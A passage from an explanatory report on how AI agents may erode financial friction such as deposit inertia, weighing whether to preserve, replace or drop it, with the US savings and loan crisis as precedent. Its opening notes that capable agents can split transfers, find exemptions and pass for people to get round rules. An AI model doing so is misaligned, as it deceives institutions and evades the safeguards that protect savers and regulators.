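Friction may differ most from insurance and capital as agents improve. More capable agents are better at splitting transfers, finding exemptions and passing for people, so friction that works this year may fail next year. Insurance and capital don't have this weakness. An agent whose owner's money is fully insured has no reason to join a run, however capable it is.

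Public offices are an exception. Hiring 18% more staff does not help for long if agents make it easy to send twice as many claims. Offices can use AI to sort and summarise what they receive, but people still have to hear disputed cases, so offices may still need to limit submissions after they expand.

### Preserve it, replace it or let it go

The best argument for preserving friction is that some mistakes are much easier to reverse than others. A regulator can repeal a notice rule that only inconvenienced customers, but can't bring back a bank that failed because the rule was missing. *Distributional AGI Safety* makes a broader argument about time. While agents are hard to connect to one another, networks of them grow slowly. If common standards make connecting them almost effortless, the networks could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. Supporters of this view can accept that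 friction is unfair and doesn't stop everything, and still want to keep it until better safeguards are ready.

People who would replace friction with other safeguards point out that nobody chose how much of it there should be. Inertia in a savings market depends on how tedious the forms are rather than how much protection banks need. Capital, insurance and subsidies can be set to match the risk, and they let savers keep the better rates that agents find. British insurers adapted when the regulator banned higher prices for loyal customers, which suggests that an industry with enough warning can manage without income from inertia. On this view, temporary friction is acceptable if it comes with an end date and a plan to fix the underlying weakness, because incumbents that profit from a delay will otherwise find reasons to extend it.

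The argument for allowing friction to disappear is that firms will adjust without being told to. Crosman reported that a sudden exodus from banks is unlikely. If agents spread gradually, a bank will see its deposits becoming less stable and have time to respond, for example by offering a better rate for money that stays. Meanwhile, every year of protection costs customers money. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents make it worthwhile to do things people would never have had time for, and rules designed around today's dangers could prevent uses that nobody has thought of yet.

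The end of the American interest-rate caps supports parts of all three views. Savers gained from higher rates, and most banks adapted. But savings and loan associations had financed long fixed-rate mortgages with deposits that suddenly cost far more. Many were already insolvent by the early 1980s, and regulators let them stay open and take bigger risks. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.
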